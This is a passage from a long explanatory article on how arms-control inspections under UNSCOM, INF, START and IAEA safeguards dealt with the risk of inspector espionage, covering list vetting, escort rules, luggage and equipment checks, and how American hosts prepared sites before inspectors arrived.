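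The complaints don't contradict each other, since an agency can withhold information from inspectors while using their access. But Ritter had a book to sell and a grievance against the officials he accused, and he had proposed the scanners himself. His evidence is strongest on the scanners, where others confirm it, and weaker on the coup attempt, where no one else does.

In his 2017 article, Ritter dated the struggle to UNSCOM's first months. Englund, who ran its operations, and his deputy Tom Brock tried to keep the CIA from directing the commission's work. Both had come from the INF inspections. In December 1991, Ritter writes, the CIA pressed for a large, confrontational inspection with many American special forces soldiers on the team. The inspection found none of the missiles the CIA expected. Brock was recalled that month, and Ritter blames CIA pressure.

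Ekeus changed his emphasis over time. In July 2002, after he had left UNSCOM and the Swedish embassy in Washington, he said on Swedish radio that the Americans had got two people onto his teams as experts. He said they wanted to know about Iraq's security services and Saddam's whereabouts, both outside the inspectors' mandate. Iraq's UN ambassador sent the UN secretary-general a translation of a newspaper version of the interview, reproduced in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002). Iraq had an interest in how the interview was worded, but BBC News separately reported the same main points. Iraq's covering letter went further than Ekeus, who said he did not know which agency the two had come from and did not believe the Americans had achieved their aim.

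### What the disclosures changed

Inspections in Iraq had already ended when the disclosures appeared. Baghdad had banned them in August 1998 and banned the remaining monitoring in October, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before American and British air strikes in December. But Baghdad had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should go back. Russia was already demanding Butler's removal. Its ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, dated the loss of confidence to Butler's report of 15 December, before the press stories, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. On 4 February Butler announced that he would leave in June.

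The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999), by a panel the Council set up in January, recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible and accept fewer whom governments supplied free of charge. The UN should also buy monitoring equipment independently and have qualified people maintain it. Governments could give the inspectors intelligence, but the relationship should be "one-way only". Springer noted that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the nuclear inspectorate. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had told one of them, Duelfer, about the camera-relay operation.

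In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose plan included most of this. The United Nations would pay the staff, who could take no instructions from any government and had to follow strict confidentiality rules. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence from governments. These rules addressed debriefings as well as planted officers, though a government could still try to question a returning citizen.

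Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the affair would damage other arms agreements. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, called Iraq "a unique case" because other states accept inspections voluntarily. Iraq also had no inspectors in the United States, so Washington did not need to fear retaliation in kind. INF inspectors openly represented the other side, but UNSCOM's authority depended on inspectors "whose loyalty is to an impartial, international organization", as Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, described the multilateral model in UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (1999).

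### The nuclear inspectors' record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civil nuclear plants since the late 1950s to check that governments do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. In 1997 it carried out 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities, according to UNIDIR. States have long feared that its inspectors might steal industrial secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a report in which the agency responds that it has "elaborate arrangements" for confidentiality and that since 1970 "there has not been any substantiated case" of unauthorised disclosure. The agency added that no inspected government had complained of one.

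This is the agency's assessment of itself. It covers leaks of information that the agency holds, so it might miss an inspector who remembered a detail and privately told his own government. Inspectors also had limited chances to learn secrets, because the standard agreement of the early 1970s let them go only to particular points in a plant where they could measure nuclear material. Still, about three-quarters of routine inspections took place in highly industrialised countries, above all Germany, Japan and Canada. These countries had the most valuable trade secrets, and Japan had pressed for especially strict rules on disclosure. They were well placed to complain, so their lack of complaints is some evidence that inspectors did not spy.

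Iran has complained repeatedly about how the IAEA protects confidential information, so the claim that no government has complained no longer holds. In September 2005 it wrote to the agency with "serious concerns" on the subject, according to a later Iranian letter that the IAEA circulated. Iran's representative complained again after Reuters obtained a confidential report about the Natanz enrichment plant in 2020, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020). A year later an Iranian official said such releases had become routine, according to IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021). Both outlets belong to the Iranian state, but the leak to Reuters was real. It doesn't show that an inspector leaked anything, because the IAEA sends such reports to its member governments.

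In September 2026 Iran made a much graver charge, that earlier breaches of confidentiality had exposed information which others then used to sabotage nuclear facilities under safeguards, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). To prove this, Iran would have to show that the saboteurs got the details from the IAEA and not from their own spies or satellites. The agency's general assurance about its record cannot disprove the charge either. In a 2002 letter, Iraq likewise accused the IAEA of serving American, British and Israeli intelligence, but the interview it offered as new evidence concerned UNSCOM.

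### The silence about INF and START

No proven case of an inspector caught spying under INF or START appears to have become public. If either government had caught inspectors spying often and blatantly, some cases would probably have come out, because opponents of the INF Treaty were looking for reasons to end it and Soviet officials protested loudly when they thought Americans had overstepped. Ritter recalls that Senator Jesse Helms and his allies called for abandoning the treaty over delays in installing an X-ray machine at Votkinsk. The arrest of a Soviet inspector in Utah would have given them a much stronger argument. In March 1990 Soviet officials called the use of the same X-ray machine an illegal intrusion into the plant's work.

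The silence is much weaker evidence against spying that was discreet, or that the host discovered and tolerated. An agency that admits a known officer in order to follow him has good reason to keep quiet, as does a government that wants to protect a treaty. The files remain secret. In July 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee heard OSIA's deputy director for counterintelligence in closed session, then wrote a classified report of more than 160 pages on START that covered counterintelligence. Its public summary, *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), warned of a "continuing need to guard against" the use of inspections as cover for illegal intelligence work. It described precautions based on lessons from the INF Treaty but mentioned no incident. Officials could have learned those lessons from catching Soviet inspectors or from four largely uneventful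 years.

The Iraq case also shows how long a discovery can stay private. UNSCOM technicians, an Iranian agent and British intelligence had all noticed suspicious signals, the last two by May 1997. The public learned of the hidden antennas only in March 1999, because American officials talked to a reporter while the UN and Washington were openly disagreeing over the inspections. In Utah, the people most likely to detect a spy worked for the FBI and OSIA and were bound by secrecy rules, so a discovery there could also have stayed private.

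## What rules governed who came, what they carried and where they went?

A host could turn away a nominee it recognised as an intelligence officer, as Washington did eight times in 1988, but it still had to receive hundreds of people it had accepted without knowing which of them might be spies. The INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes, covered an inspector from the day his government put his name on a list until his plane left. START's version, the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, came after three years of INF inspections and covered the same matters in much more detail, with 18 sections and 12 annexes.

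Both sides had almost the same rights and duties. The Federation of American Scientists notes that events at Votkinsk and Magna influenced each other. A government that tightened a rule for foreign inspectors could expect its own inspectors to face the same rule abroad, which helps explain why the rules left gaps.

### Names on a list

Each government handed over its INF lists no later than a day after the treaty took effect, and the other side had 20 days to reply. It could strike off any proposed resident monitor it found unacceptable. Visiting inspectors were harder to refuse. The protocol required the host to agree to each of them and listed only three grounds for removing a name: a criminal offence in the host country or a country where the missiles were based, an expulsion, or a breach of the inspection rules. Nearly all the people rejected in 1988 were proposed resident monitors at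 Magna, which fits these rules.

Under START, a host could refuse a visiting inspector only if he was under indictment there, or if the host had convicted or expelled him. It could refuse a monitor or a member of an aircrew on any ground. Hosts could therefore keep a suspected intelligence officer from living beside a missile plant for months, but they had to admit him as an inspector for a day or two unless one of those grounds applied. The grounds for refusing inspectors were narrow because a government free to reject any of them could have excluded the specialists who knew its missiles best.

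The START lists could name up to 400 inspectors and 300 monitors, with each person's date and place of birth and, if available, passport number. A government could amend them only once every 21 days, adding at most 30 inspectors, 25 monitors and 25 aircrew each time. After the first exchange, the host's security service therefore never had more than 80 new names to check at once, and it had 20 days to check them.

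The host gave each accepted inspector a visa within about a month, and the visa was valid for at least two years. The inspector's government did not have to apply again before each trip, so the host could not delay an inspection by processing visas slowly. If the host later decided that an inspector had broken the rules, his government had to remove him from the list of inspectors and withdraw him from the country.

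### The flight in

Inspectors had to enter through a few named airports. Under the INF protocol, Soviet teams landed at Washington or San Francisco, whichever was closer to the site they were inspecting. American teams entered the Soviet Union through Moscow or Irkutsk (later replaced by Ulan-Ude). Inspection planes had to follow established international airways. The crew had to file a flight plan at least six hours before leaving the last airfield outside the host's airspace, and the host had to approve it at least three hours before departure. These rules made it hard for inspectors to fly off course and photograph a naval base from the air.

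The inspectors' plane was inviolable. The host parked, guarded and refuelled it but could not search it, so in principle a crew could have kept a radio receiver running on the airfield. START partly closed this gap by allowing the host to put a navigator and a radio operator aboard a cargo plane flying directly to an airport near a monitored plant, before it entered the host's airspace. Scheduled commercial flights, which START inspectors could also use, were not inviolable.

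For most START inspections, the inspecting government gave at least 16 hours' notice, naming the airport and the people on the plane but not the site. The team leader named the site at least four hours after landing and no more than 24 or 48 hours after, depending on the type of inspection. The host then usually had nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors travelled in the host's vehicles by a route the host chose, so they couldn't detour past places that interested them, though they could still see what was along the route.

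START also restricted the embassy officials who met an arriving team. At Travis Air Force Base, where planes bound for San Francisco landed, the inspecting government could send no more than two officials. The embassy had to telephone their names and their car's registration number to the State Department at least four hours ahead. They could stay with the inspectors only at the point of entry, which kept them away from the inspection sites. Any host would have assumed that some embassy staff were intelligence officers.

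### Suitcases and equipment

American officials had worried that a Soviet engineer might bring in or build eavesdropping equipment. To reduce that risk, the INF protocol had escorts examine the team's equipment at the airport every time it entered the country, with the inspectors watching. The escorts had to satisfy themselves that it could not "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". A device the inspectors needed could therefore fail if it could also do something else. The escorts impounded whatever failed until the team left. Equipment that stayed in the country between visits went into tamper-proof containers, in a room that neither side could open alone. This also protected the inspectors, since the host could not secretly alter their instruments.

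Under START, an escort who wanted to impound something had to explain why. If the team leader disagreed, they wrote down both views, and their governments could take the dispute to a joint commission. The item stayed locked up in the meantime. Each government also told the other the manufacturer and model of its equipment in advance. The U.S. Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* set quantities item by item, including five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre tapes for each American team. An escort with this exact list could quickly spot anything that was not on it. The department's *Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol* required each shipping container on a pallet of monitors' cargo to carry a complete packing list.

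Hosts also searched personal luggage. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk from about a year after the treaty took effect, Lajoie said that Soviet inspectors "are not diplomats, and they are certainly not tourists". Their privileges were somewhat more limited than a diplomat's, so American customs officers in Washington and San Francisco routinely searched their bags.

The search did not extend to papers, which had the same protection as a diplomat's. START also gave inspectors the personal inviolability that diplomats have, so a host could not search their bodies or clothes. An inspector could have left with metal filings stuck to his soles. If an inspector had to leave urgently or travel to his embassy, START let the host examine his personal baggage, but not his papers.

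### Two jobs for the escorts

Lajoie said of the escorting side of his work, "I facilitate and control the Soviet inspectors." Under START, the escorts had to meet the plane, get the team through entry quickly and help it do its work, while the host arranged meals, beds, transport and medical care. The escorts also decided when and where the inspectors could move, except where the protocol gave the inspectors a right of access.

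START inspectors could speak to the host's personnel only through the escorts. This prevented them from striking up conversations with workers, one of the simplest ways to gather intelligence. The escorts had to include site representatives, so someone present knew the buildings and could answer questions about them.

If INF inspectors could not tell what a building or object was for, they asked the escort to explain. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the escort had to photograph the building or object for them, and the question, explanation and photographs all went into the inspection report. An escort who refused to talk could therefore leave a written suspicion that his own government was cheating. Escorts had to reveal enough to resolve doubts about compliance and nothing more, often deciding on the spot. On American sites, the leader of the escort team made these decisions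 as the government's official interpreter of the treaty.

Escorts had little power over an inspector who broke the rules. Under START they could tell his team leader, who was supposed to prevent further violations. If that did not work, they could put a complaint in the report, and the team leader could add a reply. Inspectors could complain about escorts in the same way.

Escorts could not control what inspectors saw and heard. At least two members of each team had to speak the host's language, so they could follow conversations around them. A team of ten could split into groups as small as two, so escorts might have to watch five groups at once. Under START, the groups could talk to one another only over equipment that the host supplied and controlled.

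According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of OSIA, some of the agency's first officers had recently commanded or served in the missile units that the treaty was abolishing. Many of the noncommissioned officers were trained Russian linguists, and many team chiefs had advanced degrees, often in Soviet studies or Russian. One directorate trained both the inspectors and the escorts, partly through rehearsals in the spring of 1988. Lajoie liked having "both sides of the coin", and the arrangement probably helped the escorts, since colleagues who inspected Soviet bases could tell them what a trained visitor looked for.

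The work was harder in Western Europe, where the American missiles were based in five allied countries. Lajoie said the Dutch, Belgians, Germans, British and Italians each had a slightly different idea of what "full escort" meant. He settled for escort practices that were consistent but not identical.

The Soviet Union had the larger escorting job because it had more sites. On the day Lajoie spoke, 87 Americans were inspecting in the Soviet Union, while the United States and its allies were hosting 41 Soviet inspectors. Soviet escorts sometimes allowed the Americans close access. In August 1988 Lajoie led a team to Kapustin Yar, a secret missile test range, to watch the Soviet Union destroy its first missile under the treaty. When a rainstorm interrupted the measuring, several inspectors stepped inside the missile's canister to keep dry. Lajoie said that four years earlier he would have been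 in serious trouble if the Soviet authorities had found him within 100 miles of the place.

### Cameras, measurements and notes

INF inspectors could bring a camera, but an escort had to take any photographs they wanted. The camera had to produce instant prints in duplicate, and each side kept one. The host therefore saw every picture and controlled where the camera pointed. Instant prints also left no roll of film for a laboratory to study later.

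START restricted photography further. The escort photographed only objects or buildings that had raised a question the inspectors could not resolve, and took two pictures of each, one for each side. The protocol specified that the two pictures be taken in sequence with a single camera on a tripod. During START's technical exhibitions, where each side displayed its weapons to the other, the escorts normally used the host's camera instead.

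When inspectors took a measurement, an inspector and an escort both signed the figure, which then went into the report. This kept either side from disputing it afterwards. The escorts could also watch the instruments in use, so an inspector could not easily measure something else with them. In one type of short-notice INF inspection, the host's staff did all the measuring.

An inspector's papers were inviolable, so the host could not read his notes. In the evening he could write down or sketch what he remembered and take it home. The host received a copy of his team's official report and could add comments, but the inspector did not have to include everything he had noticed.

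Inspectors had a duty of secrecy that lasted after their assignment ended. Under both treaties, they could not disclose what they had learned without their own government's permission. This protected the host from inspectors selling or publishing the information on their own account, but it did not stop their government from questioning them or passing their answers to its intelligence agencies.

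### Living beside the plant

A visiting team normally left within days, and its escorts chose where it went. The monitors at Votkinsk and Magna stayed longer, so they needed to buy food, exercise and fill their weekends. The INF protocol let them travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant "solely as a leisure activity", with an escort's permission. The host could send escorts along whenever it thought this necessary. These rules kept the monitors from touring distant bases and gave the host a chance to prepare for each trip, but could not prevent them from meeting people while they were out.

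The same 50-kilometre range gave the two sides different opportunities. Magna is 15 miles from Salt Lake City, so the Soviet monitors had the whole centre of a large American city within range. In Votkinsk, a closed region, Americans stood out and had no crowd of other foreigners to blend into. Ritter recalled in Truthdig that the Americans had to make an official request before an outing and that, if it was approved, Soviet officials escorted them. They walked by the lake, browsed in the shops and toured the house where Tchaikovsky was born.

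In the first weeks, Soviet escorts took each shift of American monitors to the plant by bus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The Americans worked from a compound of about two and a half acres, 50 yards from the plant's main exit. Soviet escorts and linguists were present whenever the Americans measured something. Under their own rule, the Americans always worked in pairs, which made it harder for anyone to approach an inspector alone. Equal treatment at Votkinsk and Magna was a significant issue in the early meetings between the American team leaders and their Soviet hosts.

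The rules kept escorts and interpreters with the monitors all day, so the monitors came to know them better than any other local people. The Soviet Defence Ministry had hired a group of young women, recent language graduates, to work at the Votkinsk portal, and most of the Americans were men. At least half a dozen marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times, and some people joked that INF stood for "International Nuptial Foundation". A counterintelligence officer would have noticed that the people assigned to contain the inspectors had formed the closest ties with them, and that either side could influence the other. The newspaper treats the marriages as a happy accident.

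START replaced the fixed distance with zones that the host drew for each plant. Monitors needed permission to travel in the larger zone, and the host could close places within it. Where possible, the host also defined a smaller area in which monitors could travel between work and home without permission. The monitors' drivers counted as escorts.

The START protocol also tightened the rules on radios, which monitors used while walking the plant's perimeter. Under INF, radios only had to stay within the host's limits on power and frequency. A START radio could work on only one agreed frequency and could not contain parts that would let it use others. Escorts could check this at any time. A monitor could not use his official radio to search for other people's conversations.

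A monitor could still try to set up a receiver in his rooms. Both treaties made the monitors' living quarters and offices inviolable, except for START's operations centre, which received data from the equipment at the gate. START monitors had to let escorts look at their equipment and supplies, but not at anything they kept in their quarters or protected offices. American officials had worried about this gap at Magna. But START required the host to build the monitors' permanent housing, so the host could in principle have hidden microphones there.

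### What happened if someone was caught

Inspectors had a diplomat's immunity from prosecution. If a host caught one with a stolen drawing, it could not try him unless his government expressly waived the immunity. It could demand his removal and ask for consultations about whether he had abused his privileges. If the two governments agreed that he had, START required his government to take steps to prevent a repeat. Once he had gone home, the immunity covered only what he had done as part of his official duties, so he might be prosecuted for the theft if he returned as a tourist.

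This meant that an inspector who spied took fairly little personal risk. The main risk fell on his government, which could lose an experienced inspector and face a public row. Negotiators had good reason to accept that, because if hosts could arrest inspectors, a government with something to hide could invent a charge and detain the team before it reached the right building. American inspectors in the Soviet Union would have been especially vulnerable.

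### The FBI man at the inspection agency

American officials could not rely on punishment, so they put counterintelligence into the inspection agency, OSIA, from the start. Its charter of January 1988 gave the director three deputies, one for counterintelligence. The FBI's director chose Edward Curran, a senior FBI agent, as the first counterintelligence deputy. According to Harahan's account, the other two deputies came from the State Department and the arms control side of government, so the FBI had roughly the same standing inside OSIA as the diplomats did.

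Part of Ritter's job in Curran's office was to keep the FBI in Salt Lake City informed, for the sake of reciprocity, of how Soviet officials were treating Americans at Votkinsk. Harsh treatment of one group could affect the other, which gave each government a rough check on the other.

Curran's office also had to protect American inspectors from Soviet recruitment. Two members of its staff, Ritter and an Air Force officer named Stuart O'Neill, are on the Federation of American Scientists' list of the first 19 American inspectors at Votkinsk. Colonel Englund had told Ritter that he was the advance party's counterintelligence officer. Their role was defensive, but Soviet officials could not easily have told an American sent to guard his colleagues from one sent to study the plant. American officials had the same difficulty judging the purpose of the people on Moscow's lists.

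### Fewer visits under New START

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) argued that fifteen years of START inspections had given the United States a detailed understanding of Russia's nuclear forces, and that some of the older checks might no longer be necessary. New START allowed 18 inspections a year. It also required a unique identifier on every missile and bomber, so inspectors could match a particular weapon with Russia's declared data.

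Fewer visits gave each side fewer chances to look around. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2011 that both countries might now be more confident that the other intended to comply, though each would still want to monitor the other's forces. The two countries kept some of their old caution about how inspectors arrived. Under the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, each side had five days after the treaty took effect to declare which types of aircraft would carry its inspectors, and the other then had ten days to object to any of them.

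## How did hosts prepare a site before inspectors arrived?

Escorts could keep inspectors out of a room, but they could not stop them from looking around in the places a treaty opened to them, so a host had to protect any secrets there before the team arrived. According to *Preparing Arms Control Treaty Inspection* (1998), a paper for American facility managers and security officers, adding fences, alarms and guards would not work, because inspectors would walk past them into some of the country's most sensitive facilities.

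How much a host could prepare depended on how much time it had. A missile plant about to receive resident monitors had months, while a base open to short-notice inspection might have nine hours.

### Seven months at Magna

When the INF Treaty was signed in December 1987, Ted Olsen, the local spokesman for Hercules, which ran the Utah plant, did not know where the Soviet inspectors would live or how they would operate, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Less than seven months later, 22 of them took up their posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

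Hercules had to prepare Plant No. 1, the former Pershing II plant, while it was still producing other motors. It was one of several rocket-motor plants in a larger complex. Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski, the Navy officer who led the inspection agency's detachment at Magna, worked with Hercules to put a double chain-link fence around the plant's 185 acres. The fence was nine feet high and two miles long, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet monitors could patrol it to check that nothing left except through the exits, and the Americans had a clear line where the monitors' rights stopped.

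The United States also built a single road out of the plant for large loads. Any vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, or the longest stage of one, had to leave that way. Of the 400 to 500 vehicles that passed through the gates each week, the monitors could inspect only the few with oversized cargo. Because these all used one road, Hercules and the escorts had to be ready to open vehicles in only one place, where a shelter kept the loads out of the weather during inspection.

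The treaty let the Soviet side put up to three buildings beside the portal road, within sight of the Hercules plant and its fence. The main one arrived by air in late July 1988 as four prefabricated modules, along with two small booths for watching the road exits, according to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*. Monitors in those buildings could watch the plant's yard for as long as the treaty required, so Hercules could not hide anything it moved or tested outdoors nearby.

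The Americans also had to give the Soviet delegation diagrams of the plant's perimeter and portal roads, and photographs of the types of vehicles that would come out. The monitors could have worked out most of this by watching the gate for a few weeks. The photographs probably also helped the Americans, because monitors who knew what normal traffic looked like had less reason to question it.

Soviet experts saw the Utah site while the Americans were still preparing it. In February 1988 Vladimir Sadovnikov, who ran the missile works at Votkinsk, flew to Utah with two other officials to discuss site preparations and access to medical care. Another Soviet delegation came in April to see the rocket-motor plant itself, so Hercules, which ran the plant, had to protect its work from visiting missile specialists about three months before the monitors moved in. The Federation of American Scientists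 notes that neither country had put its arms factories under continuous inspection before, so no plant manager or escort on either side had any experience of it.

Szatkowski's small staff, which included technical managers, contract specialists and security people, worked with the company to train everyone from senior managers down. Even employees with no access to secrets needed training, since any of them might meet a monitor in a shop. Lajoie flew out for a final review a week before the monitors arrived. He called the previous five months "hectic" and praised Hercules for cooperating after a difficult start. He told the local press that escorts would always accompany the inspectors, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

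The fence and the training did not protect telephone calls from interception. Escorts could not search the monitors' living quarters for a hidden receiver, so the United States had to protect the signals it might pick up. The Congressional Budget Office reported that the government had thought it necessary to improve communications security around the plant to prevent Soviet inspectors from gathering data unrelated to the treaty. The work reportedly cost about $100 million.

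The budget office did not list the work done around Magna, but its discussion of START offers a clue. Several American plants that might receive resident monitors under that treaty were possibly close to sensitive communications facilities, which the government might want to modify to prevent eavesdropping. The budget office compared this to changes already made for the INF Treaty, so at least part of the work around Magna was probably on existing communications facilities. The usual ways to protect a microwave telephone link are to encrypt the calls or move them onto buried cable, but the budget office's study does not show whether engineers did either in Utah. They seem to have worked over a wide area, since securing one plant's telephones should have cost far less than the reported price.

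### Preparing for visitors inside

Hercules could keep its monitors outside the fence, but managers of sites open to visiting teams had to plan for inspectors inside their buildings. Over about thirty years, several American agencies gave advice on how to do this, repeatedly recommending the same few tasks.

A site manager starts by listing what an outsider would want to learn and where they could see, hear or collect it. Security officers call this operations security, which means studying your own activity as an opponent would. Besides classified documents, the list might include an unusual crate by a loading door, a test schedule on a whiteboard or metal dust on a workshop floor.

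The manager then works out where the inspectors can go. This requires knowing the treaty well, because a building unrelated to banned weapons may still have a room large enough to hold one. Managers can also influence the route. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *Guide for Initial and Systematic Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) is a checklist for American sites that expected routine chemical inspections. Managers who used it decided beforehand which areas to suggest to the inspectors. They then compared the team's inspection plan with the site's work schedule and security needs, and asked for changes if necessary. They also made sure that the site diagram was unambiguous, because inspectors are likely to ask to enter a building that puzzles them.

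Next, staff move sensitive items out of the way or cover them. Covering them, known as shrouding, takes planning. ClearanceJobs' *The Open Skies Treaty and How to Be Prepared for Unexpected Guests* (2019), written for companies with classified contracts, explained that a company had to buy shielding big enough to hide the item in advance. It also had to name a person to put the shielding in place whenever visitors came, and an alternate. Otherwise, the cover may be too small, or the only person who knows about the plan may be away.

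Hosts also prepared staff for questions. According to ClearanceJobs, visitors asked to interview employees almost every time, so workers had to know which subjects to avoid. The company's guide had to answer reasonable questions without revealing secrets. Under the chemical checklist, managers recommended people for interviews, briefed them, and considered who should not be interviewed, such as a disgruntled employee. A host has a legitimate reason to keep such a person away from foreign inspectors, who might try to recruit him, but he may also be the employee most willing to tell them about a violation.

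Finally, the host's own staff hold a mock inspection, in which they play the inspectors and walk through the site to find out what a real team would notice. They then correct what went wrong and, ideally, rehearse again. Rehearsal can reveal problems that a manager at a desk would miss, such as a covered machine whose outline still shows what it is.

### Nine hours at an imagined plant

In this invented example, a plant assembles stages for long-range missiles in one building. In a second building with equally large doors, it applies a radar-absorbing coating to aircraft parts that no treaty covers. The inspectors have landed and named the plant, and the escorts have nine hours to bring them there. Most of the plant manager's tasks come from the inspection agency's chemical checklist, and any host would face similar ones.

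In the first hour the manager calls the people named in her plan, tells her superiors, and alerts other organisations that share the site. She checks what is happening that day and finds that the coating shop is due to wheel a finished wing panel across the yard at about the time the inspectors will arrive, so she postpones the move. She opens an operations centre, a room with working telephones from which she will run everything, and asks the chief escort how many inspectors are coming, their names, and whether any of their equipment will cause problems on site.

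An advance team has arrived by the third hour. The On-Site Inspection Agency promised to send chemical sites such a team within hours of notification, staffed by people who knew the treaty and had experience with inspections and escorting. The manager's hardest question for them is what to do about the coating shop. The coating machine is bolted to the floor, and the panels should stay too, although she would like to send them away by lorry. The Congressional Budget Office expected that traffic in and out of an undeclared site might be restricted soon after a country asked to inspect it, so that nobody could remove banned weapons. Even if no rule stopped the lorry, a covered load leaving the gate three hours after notice would look like cheating.

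Over the next three hours, staff lock drawings and coating samples in a cabinet too small to hold a missile stage. They drape the panels and the machine with opaque covers, clean the whiteboards, turn off the computer screens and mop up dust that an inspector's shoes might pick up. They leave enough space around each covered object for an inspector to walk round it with a tape measure. The inspector should then be able to confirm that the building contains no missile stage without learning anything about the coating.

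In the seventh and eighth hours the manager lets some of the coating staff go home early and tells the rest what they may discuss. The site's escorts get a refresher and decide with the agency's escorts which of them will answer which questions. The person giving the opening briefing rehearses it in front of the advance team. They check that it includes everything the treaty requires and decide what else to volunteer, since a little extra information can prevent a long argument about what a building is for.

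In the last hour a member of the advance team walks the route as an inspector would. He finds a gap in one of the covers and a wall calendar showing the aircraft's delivery dates, and staff fix both. He also notices a strong smell of solvent, which they can do little about in the time left. The manager decides who will meet the inspectors at the gate and checks that their workroom has a telephone and a place to lock up their equipment.

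After the inspectors arrive, she debriefs the escorts every evening so that the site can later reconstruct the whole inspection. When the inspectors leave, she assesses whether the covers worked, whether any protected information got out, and how much work the plant lost, then decides what to change. The debriefings may also help counterintelligence officers, because what the inspectors stopped to look at suggests what interests their government.

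### Sixty rehearsals, and advice to protect less

The inspection agency ran mock inspections in the spring of 1988, according to Harahan. It prepared more extensively for START. By September 1992, two years before that treaty took effect, it had carried out more than 60 mock inspections and staff assistance visits at installations that would be open to START inspectors, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Air Force and Navy took part. The mock inspections at sensitive facilities were meant to identify which equipment and information could be protected, and which should be.

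The figure combines full rehearsals with advisory visits, so it doesn't show how many bases went through a complete mock inspection. The Congressional Budget Office had expected START inspectors to make initial visits to 20 to 30 American bases. If that forecast was about right, each base received two or three rehearsals or advisory visits on average, which suggests fairly thorough coverage. The committee did not publish what the rehearsals and visits uncovered. It concluded that the agency was well prepared for its escort work, but noted that the Naval Investigative Service had much less experience of inspections than its Air Force counterpart.

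Military bases could rely on their own service for help, but the many private companies that worked for the Defense Department often had no one who had read an arms treaty. In 1990 the department set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP) to advise sites that might receive inspectors. By 1996, according to Baybutt's *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)*, the On-Site Inspection Agency ran the programme and trained teams to visit sites and assess what inspectors might learn there. The agency also produced educational material, including the chemical checklist, and its counterintelligence office supplied people for the teams.

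Other agencies contributed specialists. The National Security Agency helped with communications security, which had proved expensive around Magna. The Defense Intelligence Agency analyzed technology transfer, published literature and overhead imagery. The literature and imagery probably helped sites decide what they did not need to hide, since there was little to gain from covering a machine already described in a trade journal or a test stand already photographed by satellite.

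The Senate committee said DTIRP had helped contractors limit their security measures to information that needed protection, which reduced costs. Without such help, managers had reasons to protect too much, since they would be blamed for a leak and, if the government was paying, had little reason not to protect everything. START added to this incentive because a special access visit could be requested at any facility in the United States, though the host could limit or refuse it. The Defense Department told its agencies to plan for such visits "to the degree it believes prudent", and the committee worried that this might lead to unnecessary and expensive precautions at sites that inspectors would never visit.

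Too much protection also makes an inspection harder for the host. Escorts have to answer questions about each covered object, and a team that finds half a workshop under canvas may reasonably wonder why. If only three objects are covered, escorts can explain each one properly. The published accounts of DTIRP emphasise the savings, but escorts must have appreciated having fewer covers to explain.

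The programme outlived the agency that first ran it and passed to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which by 2009 was advising military sites and contractors on request, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009). The agency also had to ensure that its contacts with foreigners seeking advice did not compromise positions the United States was still negotiating. Advice on what to hide during an inspection could reveal what American negotiators were trying to protect.

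### Shrouds, warhead covers and X-rays

A shroud only works if the inspectors accept that it isn't hiding the thing they came to find. They can often tell from its size. If the smallest item a treaty limits is a missile stage several metres long, inspectors can measure a covered object the size of a desk and rule it out. For a large object, the host may have to lift part of the cover or offer some other proof. Shrouding also takes time. The Congressional Budget Office thought a delay of about 24 hours before inspecting an undeclared site would allow the host to do some of it.

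START banned "concealment measures" but exempted "cover or concealment practices" at missile bases. The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out that the treaty defined neither term, so it was unclear what the host was allowed to do. A cover that one side considered routine security could have led the other to complain of a violation.

When inspectors counted warheads under START, the host could cover them so that inspectors saw how many there were but not their exact shape, from which an engineer might learn something about how they performed. The covers had to fit closely enough for inspectors to be sure that none hid two warheads. Satellites cannot see inside a missile's nose, so START gave each side ten inspections a year to count the warheads on missiles ready for use. When Moscow declared in September 1990 that its SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried only three warheads each, for example,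 American intelligence could not tell whether this was true.

At Votkinsk, the Americans planned to use an X-ray machine to image missiles inside their canisters. American engineers designed it to distinguish the permitted SS-25 from the banned SS-20 without revealing the design of the SS-25's motors. Soviet officials still feared that the images would expose sensitive details, and they wanted to know what they were accepting. In April 1988, nearly two years before the machine went into service, the Americans took a Soviet delegation to Albuquerque, New Mexico, to examine a full-scale model of the scanning equipment. The treaty also allowed Moscow to install an X-ray machine at Magna, but it chose not to, so the United States never had to decide how much of its own rocket motors a Soviet X-ray image could show.

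### How Soviet hosts prepared

The Soviet Union had to prepare several times as many sites as the United States did. Most published accounts of this work come from American visitors and officials, who saw the results but could only guess what instructions had led to them.

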